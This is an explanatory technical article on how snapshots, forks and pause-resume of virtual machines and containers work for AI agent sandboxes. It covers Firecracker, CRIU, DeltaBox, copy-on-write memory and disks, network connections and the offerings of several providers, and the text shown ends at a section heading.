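# Snapshot, fork and pause-resume of virtual machines for AI agent sandboxes

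## What are snapshots, forks and pause-resume, and why do AI agents use them?

Snapshot, fork and pause-resume are three operations on the state of a running computer. A snapshot saves the state, a fork turns one running machine into several, and pause-resume stops a machine and continues it later from the same point. All three are older than AI agents, the language-model systems that act on a computer by running commands and editing files. Agents have given them a new use because an agent works inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and an hour of work can leave that sandbox in a state that takes a long time to rebuild.

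Columbia University's DAPLab, a research lab that builds such tools, gives the example of an agent debugging a broken web application. The agent has cloned the code, installed its dependencies, started the backend and frontend servers, logged in to a staging service (a test copy of a live system) and reproduced the bug in a browser. It now has three fixes to try: upgrade a dependency and migrate its configuration, change the backend code and restart the server, or change the frontend and replay the browser session. If the agent tries them one after another on the same machine, the first fix may affect the second, perhaps by leaving behind a newer package and a half-migrated database. If it starts from a clean machine each time, it has to repeat the whole setup and reproduce the bug again, which is difficult with some bugs. Taking a snapshot when the bug appears lets the agent try each fix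 from the same state.

To undo a failed attempt that changed files on disk, an agent has to restore the machine as well as the text. A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives, so on early text-based tasks an agent could backtrack by truncating the prompt history. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that this added almost no overhead. But a coding agent runs commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `pip install`, which adds Python packages, and truncating the text doesn't reverse their effects on the disk. Truncation can even make things worse. If the failed attempt upgraded a package, the truncated conversation still describes the old version, and the next command can fail for a reason that appears nowhere in the model's input.

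### Machines, containers and harnesses

A virtual machine is a computer made of software, with its own memory, processor, disk and operating system. It runs on a physical machine, called the host, which it usually shares with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the host's hardware among them. Because the hypervisor supplies all of a virtual machine's hardware, it can also stop the machine and save its entire state, including the contents of the processor's registers.

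A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It is a group of ordinary processes that the host's operating system isolates from the rest, and it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Its files are easy to copy, but its running processes are harder to copy because part of their state is in the shared kernel. Several agent services therefore use microVMs, which are virtual machines with their own kernel and few emulated devices. MicroVMs start fast and can run in large numbers. Fly.io's Sprites, described in *Agents need their own computer*, are microVMs, as are the sandboxes of the open-source project microsandbox.

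The model usually runs outside the sandbox. The harness, a program that connects the model to the sandbox, sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. A turn is one exchange in which the model requests an action and receives the result. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, treats a turn as a model step, so several commands can run inside the sandbox before the next turn begins.

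The recovery boundary separates the state that a restore brings back from the state it leaves unchanged. In the debugging case, the packages, servers and browser are inside the boundary and the staging service is outside. If the first fix writes test orders to the staging service, the orders are still there when the agent goes back to try the second fix. Files that a program in the sandbox can open as if they were local may also be outside the boundary. OpenAI's snapshots skip remote storage that a developer has mounted in the workspace, and the filesystem snapshots described in Modal's *Snapshots* leave out mounted volumes.

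### Telling the three operations apart

What separates the operations is the fate of the original and the number of machines that run afterwards.

| Operation | What happens to the original | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Stops briefly, then continues | The original alone, until someone restores the saved copy |
| Fork | Stops briefly, then continues | The original and one or more copies |
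| Pause-resume | Stops until someone resumes it | Nothing during the pause, then the same machine |

E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, uses almost the same scheme. Its *Sandbox snapshots* describes pause-resume as one-to-one, because a paused sandbox resumes as a single sandbox, and snapshots as one-to-many, because one snapshot can start many sandboxes. A fork is a shortcut for taking a snapshot and immediately restoring it several times. E2B pauses the original, captures it once, resumes it and starts up to 100 copies from the capture. A snapshot can still be restored days later, while a fork provides running copies right away.

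Restoring means starting a sandbox from a snapshot, and a rollback is a restore that replaces the current state. To roll back on E2B, the user starts a new sandbox from the earlier snapshot. Blaxel, another provider, can restore a sandbox in place, which erases everything written since the snapshot unless the user saves it in a second snapshot first.

"Pause" is ambiguous too. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA system for forking running containers, uses the word for stopping a sandbox's threads while its memory stays loaded. This suits the seconds an agent spends waiting for the model's next response. For longer waits, the system has a separate operation, "dehydrate", which writes the sandbox's private memory to disk and then frees that memory. A cloud service that keeps paused sandboxes for weeks is doing something closer to dehydrating them.

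In the debugging case, an agent with one machine would take a snapshot and roll back to it between fixes. With room for three machines, it would fork and try the fixes in parallel. If a person can't approve the chosen fix until Monday, the operator can pause the sandbox over the weekend.

### Inside the sandbox or outside it

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes two places where the harness can run. It can run inside the sandbox, next to the files, while the user's application communicates with it over the network. This is close to running an agent on a laptop. Or it can run on the developer's own server and send commands to the sandbox, which is then one tool among others. Running the harness inside the sandbox puts the keys that authorise model calls on the same machine as the code the model writes, where an attacker who slips instructions into the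 agent's input might access them. Running it outside adds a network trip to every command.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved the harness of its hosted agent service out of the container. When everything ran in one container, a container failure lost the whole session, and untrusted code ran alongside the credentials. The harness now runs elsewhere and writes each event to a log stored outside both the harness and the container. If a container fails, the model receives an error and can request a new container. If the harness fails, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last event. The median wait for the first piece of a response also fell by roughly 60%, because the model no longer had to wait for a container that some sessions never used.

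What a snapshot contains depends on whether the agent's harness runs inside or outside the virtual machine. If the harness runs inside, a full snapshot includes its memory and any part of the conversation held there, and each fork is another agent with the same history and keys. If it runs outside, the snapshot doesn't include the agent, so someone has to save the conversation separately and match it to the snapshot later.

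### Three levels of saved state

Products use "checkpoint" and "snapshot" for saves of quite different scope. The narrowest covers the conversation and the harness's own records. For example, OpenAI's `RunState` holds the model's messages, the approvals given so far and the agent's position in its task. OpenAI keeps this separate from the information needed to reconnect to a sandbox and from copies of the workspace's files, which it calls snapshots.

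The next level is files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can return files to an earlier point without changing the conversation, so the two levels can be restored independently. Claude Code backs up files that the agent changes through its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that a rewind does not undo changes made by shell commands. A snapshot of the whole filesystem includes those changes, because it captures what is on the disk regardless of which program wrote it. But it loses everything that was running. After a save of the kind described in E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, the sandbox reboots, so the debugging agent would find its packages and code edits in place, but its servers down and its browser closed.

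Only a snapshot of the whole machine, including memory, processes and disk, restores the moment when the bug was on the screen. The memory and disk also have to come from the same moment. Dong and colleagues describe what goes wrong otherwise. If a system rolls back only the files, a running process keeps using contents that no longer exist on disk. If it rolls back only the process, that process works on files that have changed since its state was saved.

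Some evidence suggests that the level matters in practice. DAPLab ran one search procedure on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with several ways of saving state. With Docker, a common container system, only files were saved, and the agent did about as well as when it made twenty separate attempts from a clean start and kept the best. A set-up that also saved process memory but lost the terminal session did worse. DAPLab's own tool, Waypoint, which also keeps the terminal, matched the accuracy of the twenty attempts in under ten minutes, compared with more than two hours for the attempts. DAPLab is promoting Waypoint, and it attributes the second set-up's poor result partly to slow saves, so it is unclear from this test how much the missing terminal mattered. Still, saving more state is evidently not always better if the save leaves out something the agent depends on.

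### From live migration to agent sandboxes

Virtual machines date from the 1960s. Live migration, the operation closest to today's pause-resume, moves a running virtual machine from one physical host to another. The hypervisor copies memory across while the machine still runs, then stops it briefly to send the last changes. Only the copy on the new host keeps running. By 2005 researchers could move a server for the video game Quake 3 this way with 60 milliseconds of downtime.

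In 2009, *SnowFlock*, by Lagar-Cavilla, Whitney and colleagues, presented "VM fork", which clones a running virtual machine into many replicas on different hosts, all with the same initial state. It was meant for parallel computing and sudden peaks of load. Live migration would have been little help. As SnowFlock's developers explain in *The Architecture of Open Source Applications*, it shortens the gap between stopping the original and starting the copy, but not the time from requesting a clone to having it run, because all the memory must still be copied first. CodeSandbox, which hosts development environments, also found copying memory too slow. Its service could copy 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, but its machines could have 6 gigabytes or more. Its engineers turned to the much older `fork` call of the Unix operating system, which gives a process a twin that shares its memory until one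 of them changes something (copy-on-write).

Snapshots then became widely used in serverless computing, where a cloud provider starts a machine for a customer's function only when a request arrives. Starting from a snapshot of an already prepared machine avoids much of the startup delay. According to Dong and colleagues, designers of these systems worked on fast restores and treated taking the snapshot as offline work, since nobody was waiting for it. An agent that saves its state after nearly every action has to wait for each snapshot, so it needs both taking and restoring snapshots to be fast.

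Cloudflare then launched a commercial sandbox for agents in June 2025. Fly.io released Sprites, which it bills as sandboxes with checkpoint and restore, on 9 January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*). In April 2026 Cloudflare announced snapshots, giving the example of a developer who closes a laptop during code review and later opens it again to continue. The company argued that without snapshots, an agent's operator must either pay for an idle machine or wait for everything to be installed again. Vercel added a fork command to its sandbox service in July 2026 (Codina Segura, Lienard and colleagues, 2026, *Vercel Sandbox supports forking*).

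### What current services offer

The companies' own documentation gives the following picture for three providers. The entries for Daytona come from Daytona's *Persistence*.

| Service | What a snapshot can hold | How copies start | Stopping and continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Files and memory | Fork of the running sandbox | Pause keeps memory by default |
| Daytona, virtual machines | Files, or files and memory | Fork of the running sandbox | Pause keeps memory |
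| Daytona, containers | Files | New sandboxes from saved files | Stop clears memory |
| Modal | Files, one directory, or files and memory (experimental) | New sandboxes from a snapshot | Save, end the sandbox, start a new one |

E2B's documentation says it saves live process memory as well as files. Dong and colleagues ran E2B's software and found that it saved the whole virtual machine, although Guo and colleagues list E2B among the services that save only files. E2B says pausing takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory and resuming takes about 1 second. Daytona advertises resuming in under a second, and CodeSandbox says restoring a memory snapshot takes 0.5 to 2 seconds.

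Services can use the same word for very different operations. A fork at Blaxel copies files and running processes. Codina Segura and colleagues state that a fork of a running sandbox at Vercel starts from its latest saved state and leaves out what is in memory at that moment. According to Tensorlake's *Snapshots*, a snapshot saves only files by default.

Modal's experimental memory snapshots have the most restrictions. Taking one currently ends the original sandbox, the snapshot expires after seven days, and background processes that a user launched through Modal's command interface are not restored properly. A debugging agent that started its two servers this way would lose them, even though the snapshot includes memory.

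## How is a running virtual machine saved, copied and restarted?

Firecracker, an open-source hypervisor from Amazon, runs the microVMs behind AWS's serverless functions and several agent services. A saved machine consists of its processor state, memory and disk, which a Firecracker snapshot keeps in separate files.

### Taking the snapshot

The operator first pauses the microVM, which stops its virtual processors. The emulated devices, which run on the host, have to stop too. The machine's state is split between these devices and the memory of the guest (the system inside the virtual machine). crosvm's *Architecture*, the design notes of another hypervisor, points out that no program can read all of this state at a single instant. If a network device kept delivering packets during the copy, it would change memory that the hypervisor had already saved.

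The hypervisor then writes two files, as Firecracker's documentation describes. The small state file holds the processors' registers and the state of each emulated device, such as the network card. The memory file is a byte-for-byte copy of the guest's memory, so a machine with 4 GiB of memory produces a 4 GiB file. This copy includes the guest's kernel, with its tables of processes, open files and terminals, so Firecracker can restore them all without interpreting the bytes.

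Firecracker leaves the operator to copy the virtual disk, usually a file on the host, before the machine runs again. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes an agent platform that at first paused the machine, captured its state, memory and disk, uploaded them together and destroyed the machine to free the host. This worked as a proof of concept, but saving or restoring a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could mean moving 144 GiB to or from storage.

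### Why memory and disk must come from the same moment

The guest's kernel keeps part of the filesystem in memory. When a program writes a file, the data usually goes into a cache first and reaches the disk some seconds later. The kernel also caches directories and the list of free disk blocks. As a result, neither the memory nor the disk alone is a complete record of the files.

Suppose the operator of the debugging agent saves the memory at noon and copies the disk at 12:01, while the machine keeps running. In that minute the agent installs a package, whose files fill disk blocks that were free at noon. After a restore, the kernel's memory still lists those blocks as free, so it can write a log file over the package. Combining an older disk with newer memory causes a different failure. The kernel's cache marks a file as already written, so the kernel doesn't write it again. Once the kernel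 drops the cached copy, the next read returns whatever is on the old disk. In both cases the machine may run for a while before anything fails, and the error can appear far from its cause.

Restoring from a disk copy alone is safer than restoring from a disk copy and a memory image that don't match. The disk copy is like the disk of a computer that lost power. The latest writes are missing, but most modern filesystems can repair themselves at the next boot. A machine that restarts from a memory image doesn't boot, so it skips this repair.

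CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool that saves processes rather than whole machines, has the same problem. By default it kills the processes after saving them. CRIU's manual calls the option to leave them running "pretty dangerous", because they may delete files that the saved copies still need. A filesystem snapshot is the minimum precaution when using this option.

### Restoring, and loading memory on demand

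To restore a machine, the operator starts a new Firecracker process and gives it the state file, the memory file and the disk. Firecracker maps the memory file, which means the host's kernel links a range of memory addresses to the file's contents without reading them all first. This lets the guest start almost at once, whereas reading 4 GiB from an ordinary drive could take several seconds. When the guest first accesses a page (a 4 KiB piece of memory), the processor raises a page fault, the host reads that page from the file, and the guest continues.

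The mapping is private, so when the guest writes to a page, the host gives it a separate copy and leaves the file unchanged. The file must stay in place and unedited for as long as the machine runs, because any edit would corrupt the guest's memory. *Fast Snapshot Load* describes a similar design for QEMU, an older and more general machine emulator.

On-demand loading mostly spreads the wait over the guest's first work rather than removing it. Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots*, measured this delay with ten small serverless functions in Firecracker. A minimal function that took 1 millisecond on a machine already in memory took 182 milliseconds after a restore, plus 50 milliseconds to load the machine's state. Page faults caused the difference. The host served them one at a time, and the pages were scattered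 through the file in runs of two or three, so the drive delivered about 43 MB per second, although it was capable of 850.

Ustiugov and colleagues also found that a restored function touched only 24 MB of memory on average, and nearly the same pages on every run. For seven of the ten functions, more than 97% of the pages were identical from one input to another. They used this regularity to build REAP (record and prefetch). During the first run after a restore, a program outside the virtual machine handles the page faults and records the position of each page. It then copies those pages into one compact file. On later runs, REAP reads that file in a single operation and places the pages in the guest's memory before starting the guest. Any page missing from the file still loads on demand.

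For the minimal function, fetching the scattered pages in parallel made the run 1.9 times faster. Reading them from the compact file took 29 milliseconds, about a third as long as the parallel reads, and bypassing the host's file cache reduced this to 15 milliseconds. Across all the functions, REAP removed 97% of page faults and made the start from a snapshot 3.7 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 1.04 to 9.7 times. The recording run was 28% slower on average.

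It is less clear how much REAP would help an agent's sandbox. It helped least with a video function whose later inputs had a different shape from the recorded one. An agent that returns to a snapshot to try another fix deliberately does something different, unlike a serverless function, which does the same job each time. The sandbox would probably use the same memory pages for the kernel, shell and running servers, but its other pages might differ. *FaaSnap*, a later system, handles such changes better. In tests that also used serverless functions, it was up to 3.5 times faster than REAP and averaged only 3.5% slower than a snapshot already cached in memory.

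All this assumes that the file is on the same host. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, wrote that getting the data to the right place was the largest challenge in building SnapStart, AWS's service for starting functions from snapshots. If every page fault required a network request, the delays would quickly cancel the benefit. *SnapShare* (2026) therefore combines the two approaches for snapshots in remote storage. Its system preloads the pages that a function is known to need and fetches the others when the guest touches them.

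### Saving only what has changed

An operator who saves the same machine repeatedly can write only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot. Firecracker can have the host's kernel mark each memory page that the guest changes. A differential snapshot then contains only the marked pages and the processor and device state, and Firecracker clears the marks after each snapshot. For a machine with 4 GiB of memory, the memory files for one full snapshot and three differential snapshots of 200 MiB each total about 4.6 GiB, compared with 16 GiB for four full snapshots.

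A differential snapshot can't start a machine by itself. The operator has to copy its pages over a full memory file, working from the oldest snapshot to the newest, and pair the result with the newest state file. The operator still has to make the matching copy of the disk separately.

Tracking also uses some processor time. Firecracker 1.13 added an alternative that estimates which pages have changed from the host's record of which pages are in memory. The estimate can include unchanged pages, and it works only if the host never swaps memory to disk. Firecracker 1.15 fixed a bug that corrupted the memory files of differential snapshots on x86 machines with more than 3 GiB of memory, a size that a coding agent's sandbox can easily reach. Firecracker's built-in check covers only the state file, so an operator might not have noticed the damage until a restored machine malfunctioned.

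Page tracking can also shorten the pause. CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* describes a method in which CRIU copies the memory while the processes run, then freezes them and copies only the pages that changed in the meantime. Live migration of virtual machines uses the same idea.

Cortex went further and stopped storing whole files. It cuts a disk into 16 MiB chunks and names each chunk by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so it needs to store identical chunks only once. A disk snapshot is a list of hashes plus any new chunks. An agent that changes 20 chunks adds at most 320 MiB of data, even on a 128 GiB disk, but small edits scattered over 20 chunks can add just as much. For memory, Cortex uses smaller chunks of 512 KiB.

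### Forking memory

If ten Firecracker processes privately map the same memory file, the host can keep one shared copy of each unchanged page, and each machine gets its own copy of the pages it changes. PandaStack's *Snapshots and forks* describes a sandbox service that forks machines this way and advertises forks in about 50 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues object that the original machine's memory must first be written to storage, which is slow for programs that hold tens of gigabytes. Their system, TimeTravelContainer, shares the live memory directly.

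The system marks every memory page as read-only in the hardware at the moment of the fork, although programs are still allowed to write to them. The first write to a page causes a fault. The system then copies that page, makes the copy writable and lets the program continue. Later writes to the same page run at full speed.

*Themis* (2026), which presents a tool that forks a whole virtual machine to look for filesystem bugs, describes an easy mistake. The processor keeps a small cache of recently used memory addresses and the permissions they had. If the fork doesn't empty that cache, the child can keep writing to recently used pages without a fault, which also changes the parent's memory because the two share those pages. The busiest pages, such as the kernel's stack, are most at risk.

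Copy-on-write saves memory by letting forks share the memory they haven't changed. If a machine has *S* of memory and each of *N* forks changes *d* of it, full copies need *N* × *S*, while copy-on-write needs *S* + *N* × *d*. For example, twenty full copies of a 4 GiB machine need 80 GiB, while twenty copy-on-write forks that each change 200 MiB need 4 GiB plus 20 × 200 MiB, or about 8 GiB.

How realistic the 200 MiB figure is depends on the work. Guo and colleagues ran six branches of Innovus, a chip-layout program, on a large design. Right after the fork, the branches together used 14.0 GB, against 50.1 GB for separate copies, a saving of 72%. After each branch had run its checks and three rounds of edits, the totals were 40.9 and 62.4 GB, a saving of 34%. Each branch had grown by about 4.5 GB, while each separate copy had grown by about 2 GB. On a smaller design, the saving fell only from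 70% to 56%. An operator who decides how many forks to put on a host from their memory use right after forking could run out of memory as they diverge.

*Aquifer* (2026) reports that a restored microVM in serverless computing writes to almost every page it touches, so sharing saves memory mainly on the pages it does not touch. Mapping the pages piece by piece was also 2.6 times slower per page than copying them, so Aquifer copies each page into the guest when the guest needs it.

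### Forking the disk

Some filesystems, such as XFS and Btrfs, can copy a file by "reflink". The new file points to the same disk blocks as the old one, and the filesystem allocates a new block only when either file changes. A virtual machine's disk is often a single large file, so one reflink can copy the entire disk almost instantly, as PandaStack does. Cortex instead shares data chunk by chunk. A small server on the host presents the chunks to the guest as an ordinary disk, fetches a chunk when the guest reads from it, and makes a private copy when the guest first writes to it.

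Containers more often use a layered filesystem such as OverlayFS, which puts a writable layer on top of read-only ones. Changing one line of a large file normally copies the whole file into the writable layer. Reads also slow down as layers accumulate, because a lookup may have to go through all of them. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forks entire desktops for agents that use graphical programs. It reports that reading a 1 MB file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with fifty. An agent that added a layer after every action could reach fifty in one task. Reads of data that a branch had already changed stayed fast, because that data was in the top layer.

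Reflinks avoid the layers, but they share data only on disk. The host caches each file separately, so if twenty containers read the same 100 MB library through reflinked copies, the host's memory holds 2 GB of identical data. Huang and colleagues changed the Linux kernel so that branches share cached file pages too. To prevent a mismatch between memory and disk here too, a branch may use a shared page only if the filesystem confirms that the branches still share the block behind it.

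### Saving processes instead of a machine

A container has no hypervisor that could copy all its memory and devices at once. The Unix `fork` call is not a full substitute, because it copies only one process and, within it, only the calling thread. Guo and colleagues note that a program with several threads and processes would crash or hang after such a copy. CRIU instead saves the memory, threads, open files, process number and signal settings of every process in the tree, and rebuilds them one by one on restore. It leaves out the kernel and the rest of what a whole-machine snapshot would contain.

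The host's kernel holds this state in many different forms, and CRIU needs code for each of them. If it has no code for one, the save fails. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists several cases that an agent could run into. CRIU can't save a process that is running under a debugger, because it needs the same kernel interface that the debugger is using. It also can't save a graphical program connected to an ordinary display server outside the saved group, because part of the program's state is in that server. Huang and colleagues solve this by running the display server inside the container. A virtual machine snapshot has neither problem as long as the debugger and the display server run inside the guest, because the hypervisor copies the guest's memory without handling processes individually.

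CRIU is also slow at making copies. It writes all the memory to disk, and each restored copy gets its own set of pages. TClone keeps CRIU's way of rebuilding processes, but shares memory between the copies and writes the durable version in the background. With sixteen copies of a desktop running at once, CRIU took more than 50 seconds and TClone about 10. Over whole tasks, including time spent waiting for the model, TClone was up to 1.5 times faster than CRIU and up to 1.9 times faster than copying virtual machines. In that comparison, every branch copied the virtual machine's full state, so the result doesn't show how TClone compares with forks that map memory on demand.

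TClone needs a modified Linux kernel, which many users can't install. TimeTravelContainer builds on gVisor, a Google program that runs as an ordinary process and provides the functions of a Linux kernel. gVisor keeps the tables of processes and open files in its own memory, so TimeTravelContainer can copy them without administrator rights. It forked a prepared Innovus session in 1.03 seconds, against 86.5 seconds for saving the design and loading it into a new Innovus process. That is 84 times as fast, but Guo and colleagues did not time a virtual machine snapshot for comparison. Dong and colleagues instead restore a process by forking a frozen copy of it.

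### Network connections

Connections inside a virtual machine generally survive a restore, because both ends are in the saved memory. In the debugging case, the browser would still be connected to the local frontend. The connection to the staging service may not survive, because the computer at the other end kept running. That computer may have closed the connection, or exchanged data that the restored machine has no record of.

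Firecracker doesn't guarantee that open network connections survive a restore. It also closes connections over vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, by design, so a harness that sends commands through vsock has to reconnect. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to check their connections after a restore and reopen them if necessary, which AWS's libraries mostly do automatically. The debugging agent's browser would still have its login cookie in memory, so it could probably reconnect to the staging service without logging in again.

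CRIU's *TCP connection* explains how CRIU can preserve an outside connection. TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, numbers the bytes that each side sends. CRIU puts the connection into repair mode and reads those numbers, along with any data still waiting to go out or to reach the program. On restore, it writes them into a new connection without sending anything to the other side. While the connection is missing, a firewall rule blocks incoming packets, because the kernel would otherwise answer them with a reset, which would end the connection. The restored process also needs its old network address.

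That works for one copy, but two copies would look like the same client to the server and send it different data under the same sequence numbers. TClone therefore closes outside connections at every fork and rebuilds only the internal ones. CRIU's *CLI/opt/--tcp-close* describes an option with a similar purpose, which drops existing connections but lets a server keep accepting new ones.

Forked virtual machines also start with identical network addresses. Firecracker's *network for clones* recommends giving each copy an isolated network on the host and translating the address on its outgoing traffic. According to *Networking — NATID mode*, PandaStack does this for every sandbox and gives them all the same internal address, so a restored guest never has to change its settings. Copies also start with the same random-number state, which is a security problem.

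### Attached hardware and other hosts

The state of a physical GPU is harder to save than that of an emulated device, because the hypervisor already has the emulated device's state. A program may have loaded gigabytes of data into the GPU's own memory, and CRIU's developers say no general method exists for reading such state out of an arbitrary device. And the host that restores the program may not have the same GPU. Guo and colleagues say that TimeTravelContainer can fork containers that use GPUs on Linux, but they measured only chip-design tools running on CPUs. The agent's model usually runs outside the sandbox, so its GPUs aren't affected, but the limit matters when the agent's task needs a GPU, for example to train a small model.

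Emulated devices can also fail after a restore. Firecracker 1.16 fixed a bug in the serial console, the text channel to the guest. If a snapshot was taken while the guest was sending text, the restored guest waited for a signal that never came, and its console produced no output.

A snapshot may not work properly on another host if the two hosts' processors or kernels differ. Programs often check at startup which instructions the processor supports, and a restored program keeps using that answer. If the new host lacks one of those instructions, the program can crash. The usual precaution is a CPU template, which hides from the guest any processor features that the hosts don't all share. In older tests by Firecracker's developers on Intel machines, a snapshot from a Linux 4.14 host worked on a Linux 5.10 host, but in the other direction the network devices stopped responding. On ARM machines,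 snapshots couldn't move between host kernel versions at all.

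## How can a sandbox be checkpointed after every agent step?

To undo any single command, an agent needs a checkpoint after every step. The time spent saving the whole machine adds up, even though a step typically changes only a few files and memory pages. Dong and colleagues measured this time in Firecracker, using agents that searched through alternative fixes for bugs in open-source Python projects. A full snapshot took 7.7 to 9.5 seconds, and restoring it took about a quarter of a second. A differential snapshot took only about half a second, but restoring it took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds because changes from a chain of earlier snapshots had to be merged.

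Such delays matter more when the model responds quickly. Suppose a step needs a checkpoint that takes 0.5 seconds and a restore that takes 1.5 seconds. If nothing overlaps, saving and restoring take up half of the step when the model responds in 2 seconds, but 9% when it responds in 20 seconds.

Smaller machines take less time to save. Dong and colleagues also tested the hypervisor of CubeSandbox, an open-source sandbox from Tencent Cloud, and measured 148 to 226 milliseconds per checkpoint for a machine with only 512 MB of memory. CubeSandbox had no rollback feature at the time, but Tencent Cloud's *CubeSandbox v0.3.0* (2026), the release notes for a June version, advertises "hundred-millisecond" snapshots and rollbacks. E2B's hosted service is slower and takes about 4 seconds to pause each gibibyte of memory.

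On E2B's hosted service, each snapshot drops the sandbox's active connections, including terminals and command streams, so a harness that saves after every step has to reconnect every time. The service can also reject a pause request while the host is still finishing the previous snapshot of the same sandbox.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Crab* that a full checkpoint at every turn is correct but uses too many resources when many sandboxes share a host. Their system chooses which turns to save. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a way to save every turn without saving memory. Its harness runs each command to completion and forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. A restore boots a new microVM from the saved filesystem. This would suit an agent that only edits code and runs tests, but the debugging agent couldn't keep its two servers and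 its browser running between turns.

### How DeltaBox saves files

Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox saves only what changed since the last checkpoint. It runs inside a Firecracker microVM with a modified Linux kernel and handles files and process memory separately.

To checkpoint files, DeltaBox extends OverlayFS, a layered filesystem. Ordinary OverlayFS fixes its list of layers when the system mounts it. Changing the list means unmounting the filesystem, which takes tens of milliseconds and isn't possible while a program has a file open there. DeltaBox adds a kernel command that changes the list while programs keep running. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. A rollback restores the earlier checkpoint's list of layers. Neither operation copies file contents, and each took less than 2 milliseconds in tests.

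A program that opened a file before the checkpoint, such as a server writing to its log, still has a reference to the old layer, and further writes there would alter the saved state. DeltaBox therefore numbers the checkpoints and records, for each file, the number that was current when the kernel last looked the file up. When a program writes to the file, the kernel compares the recorded number with the current one. If they differ, it looks the file up again and copies it into the new layer before writing.

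That copy could write a lot of data to disk if the file is large. DeltaBox therefore stores its layers on XFS and uses reflinks, so only the 4 KB blocks that the program changes take up new space. In tests with real agent edits, XFS and reflinks together reduced the data written to disk per edit from 315 KB to 141 KB for files of 128 to 256 KB.

### How DeltaBox saves memory

DeltaBox keeps two copies of the agent's process at each checkpoint. One is a CRIU dump of the memory pages that changed since the previous dump. The other is a frozen process, which Dong and colleagues call a template. To create the template, DeltaBox has the agent's process call `fork` when it has no operation in progress. The parent then stops itself and stays in memory as the template, while the child continues as the agent. The two share memory through copy-on-write, so the template uses little extra memory at first.

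To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current agent process, switches the files to the earlier layers and forks a new child from the template. The child continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. The template stays frozen, so a search can return to the same point many times.

The agent's process has to call `fork` itself because `fork` copies only the calling thread. If another thread holds a lock during the call, the child could wait for that lock forever. The usual client libraries for models run background threads and keep network connections open, so DeltaBox moves them into a separate proxy process, which sends the agent's requests and stores the responses until the agent collects them. An agent built on one of those libraries would need adapting, although Dong and colleagues list "no code changes" among their design requirements.

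A `fork` call also copies only one process. Dong and colleagues measured it on a small Python agent with about 15 MB of memory. The debugging agent's servers and browser are separate processes with far more memory, so restoring them would require more than this call, and the measured times are little help in estimating how long that would take.

After a restore, the child's first write to each page it shares with the template causes a short delay while the page is copied. DeltaBox reduces these delays for the agent by running a background thread on another processor core. The thread triggers the copying early by reading one byte of each writable page and writing it back unchanged.

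Templates use up memory as the agent diverges from them, so DeltaBox keeps a limited number and discards the least recently used. If a search returns to a checkpoint whose template is gone, DeltaBox rebuilds the process from the CRIU dump. In tests, this took 8.0 milliseconds, compared with 5.1 milliseconds with a template. The dumps are stored in a filesystem in the virtual machine's memory, so they would survive a crash of the agent's process but not the loss of the virtual machine.

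Deleting old dumps can also cause failures, because a tree search may return to a state it left long ago if later results make that state look promising. If the state's dump no longer exists, the restore fails. The search doesn't count the failed attempt, so it picks the same state again, and this can continue until time runs out. DeltaBox deletes only the dumps of states that the search can no longer choose. On nine tasks, this rule reduced dump storage by 46 to 63% compared with keeping every dump.

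### Matching the two and hiding the work

DeltaBox switches the file layers while CRIU has the agent's process stopped for the dump, so the saved files and memory come from the same moment. If the dump fails, DeltaBox reverses the switch and reports an error, so the search never receives an incomplete checkpoint. When restoring a checkpoint, it switches the file layers before the new process starts running.

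DeltaBox checkpoints the sandbox while the agent is waiting for the model to respond. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the model took between 1 and 9 seconds to respond and the checkpoint stopped the agent for about 15 milliseconds, so the checkpoint added no delay. A proxy keeps the connection to the model open during the checkpoint. The delay from a restore is harder to avoid, because the search can't take its next step until the restore has finished.

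DeltaBox also skips the full save when a step only reads. It uses a set of rules to recognise commands such as `grep`, `cat` and `ls`, and 62% of the 1,689 checkpoints in a sample of searches were for such steps. Skipping mainly saves memory, since most of the saving time was already hidden. But returning to a skipped step took 22 to 28 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 6 for a step saved in full. The rules have to be strict because some of these commands can also change files. For example, `find` can delete files, and `cat` can write its output to a file.

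DeltaBox also uses checkpoint and restore to clean up after tests, which leave temporary files that could affect later steps. It takes a checkpoint before the tests run and restores it after the agent has read the results. The agent keeps the results, but the temporary files are gone.

### How much time DeltaBox saves

On average, a checkpoint took 14.57 milliseconds and a restore from a template took 5.14. Dong and colleagues also replayed five searches of 100 steps each, with a model that took about 2 seconds to respond. Saving and restoring took up 3 to 6% of the running time with DeltaBox, compared with 47 to 77% with Firecracker's differential snapshots and with CubeSandbox's hypervisor. DeltaBox had to save every step in full for this test, so it could not gain an advantage by skipping read-only steps.

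The comparison may overstate DeltaBox's advantage, because it counts whole-machine checkpoints as time the agent spends waiting. That is reasonable if the agent runs inside the virtual machine, where a pause also stops its exchange with the model. But a harness outside the machine could take the snapshot while the model is generating its response, and a half-second checkpoint would often finish before the response does. Restores would still cause a delay, as would checkpoints when the model responds quickly.

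### Keeping GPUs busy in training

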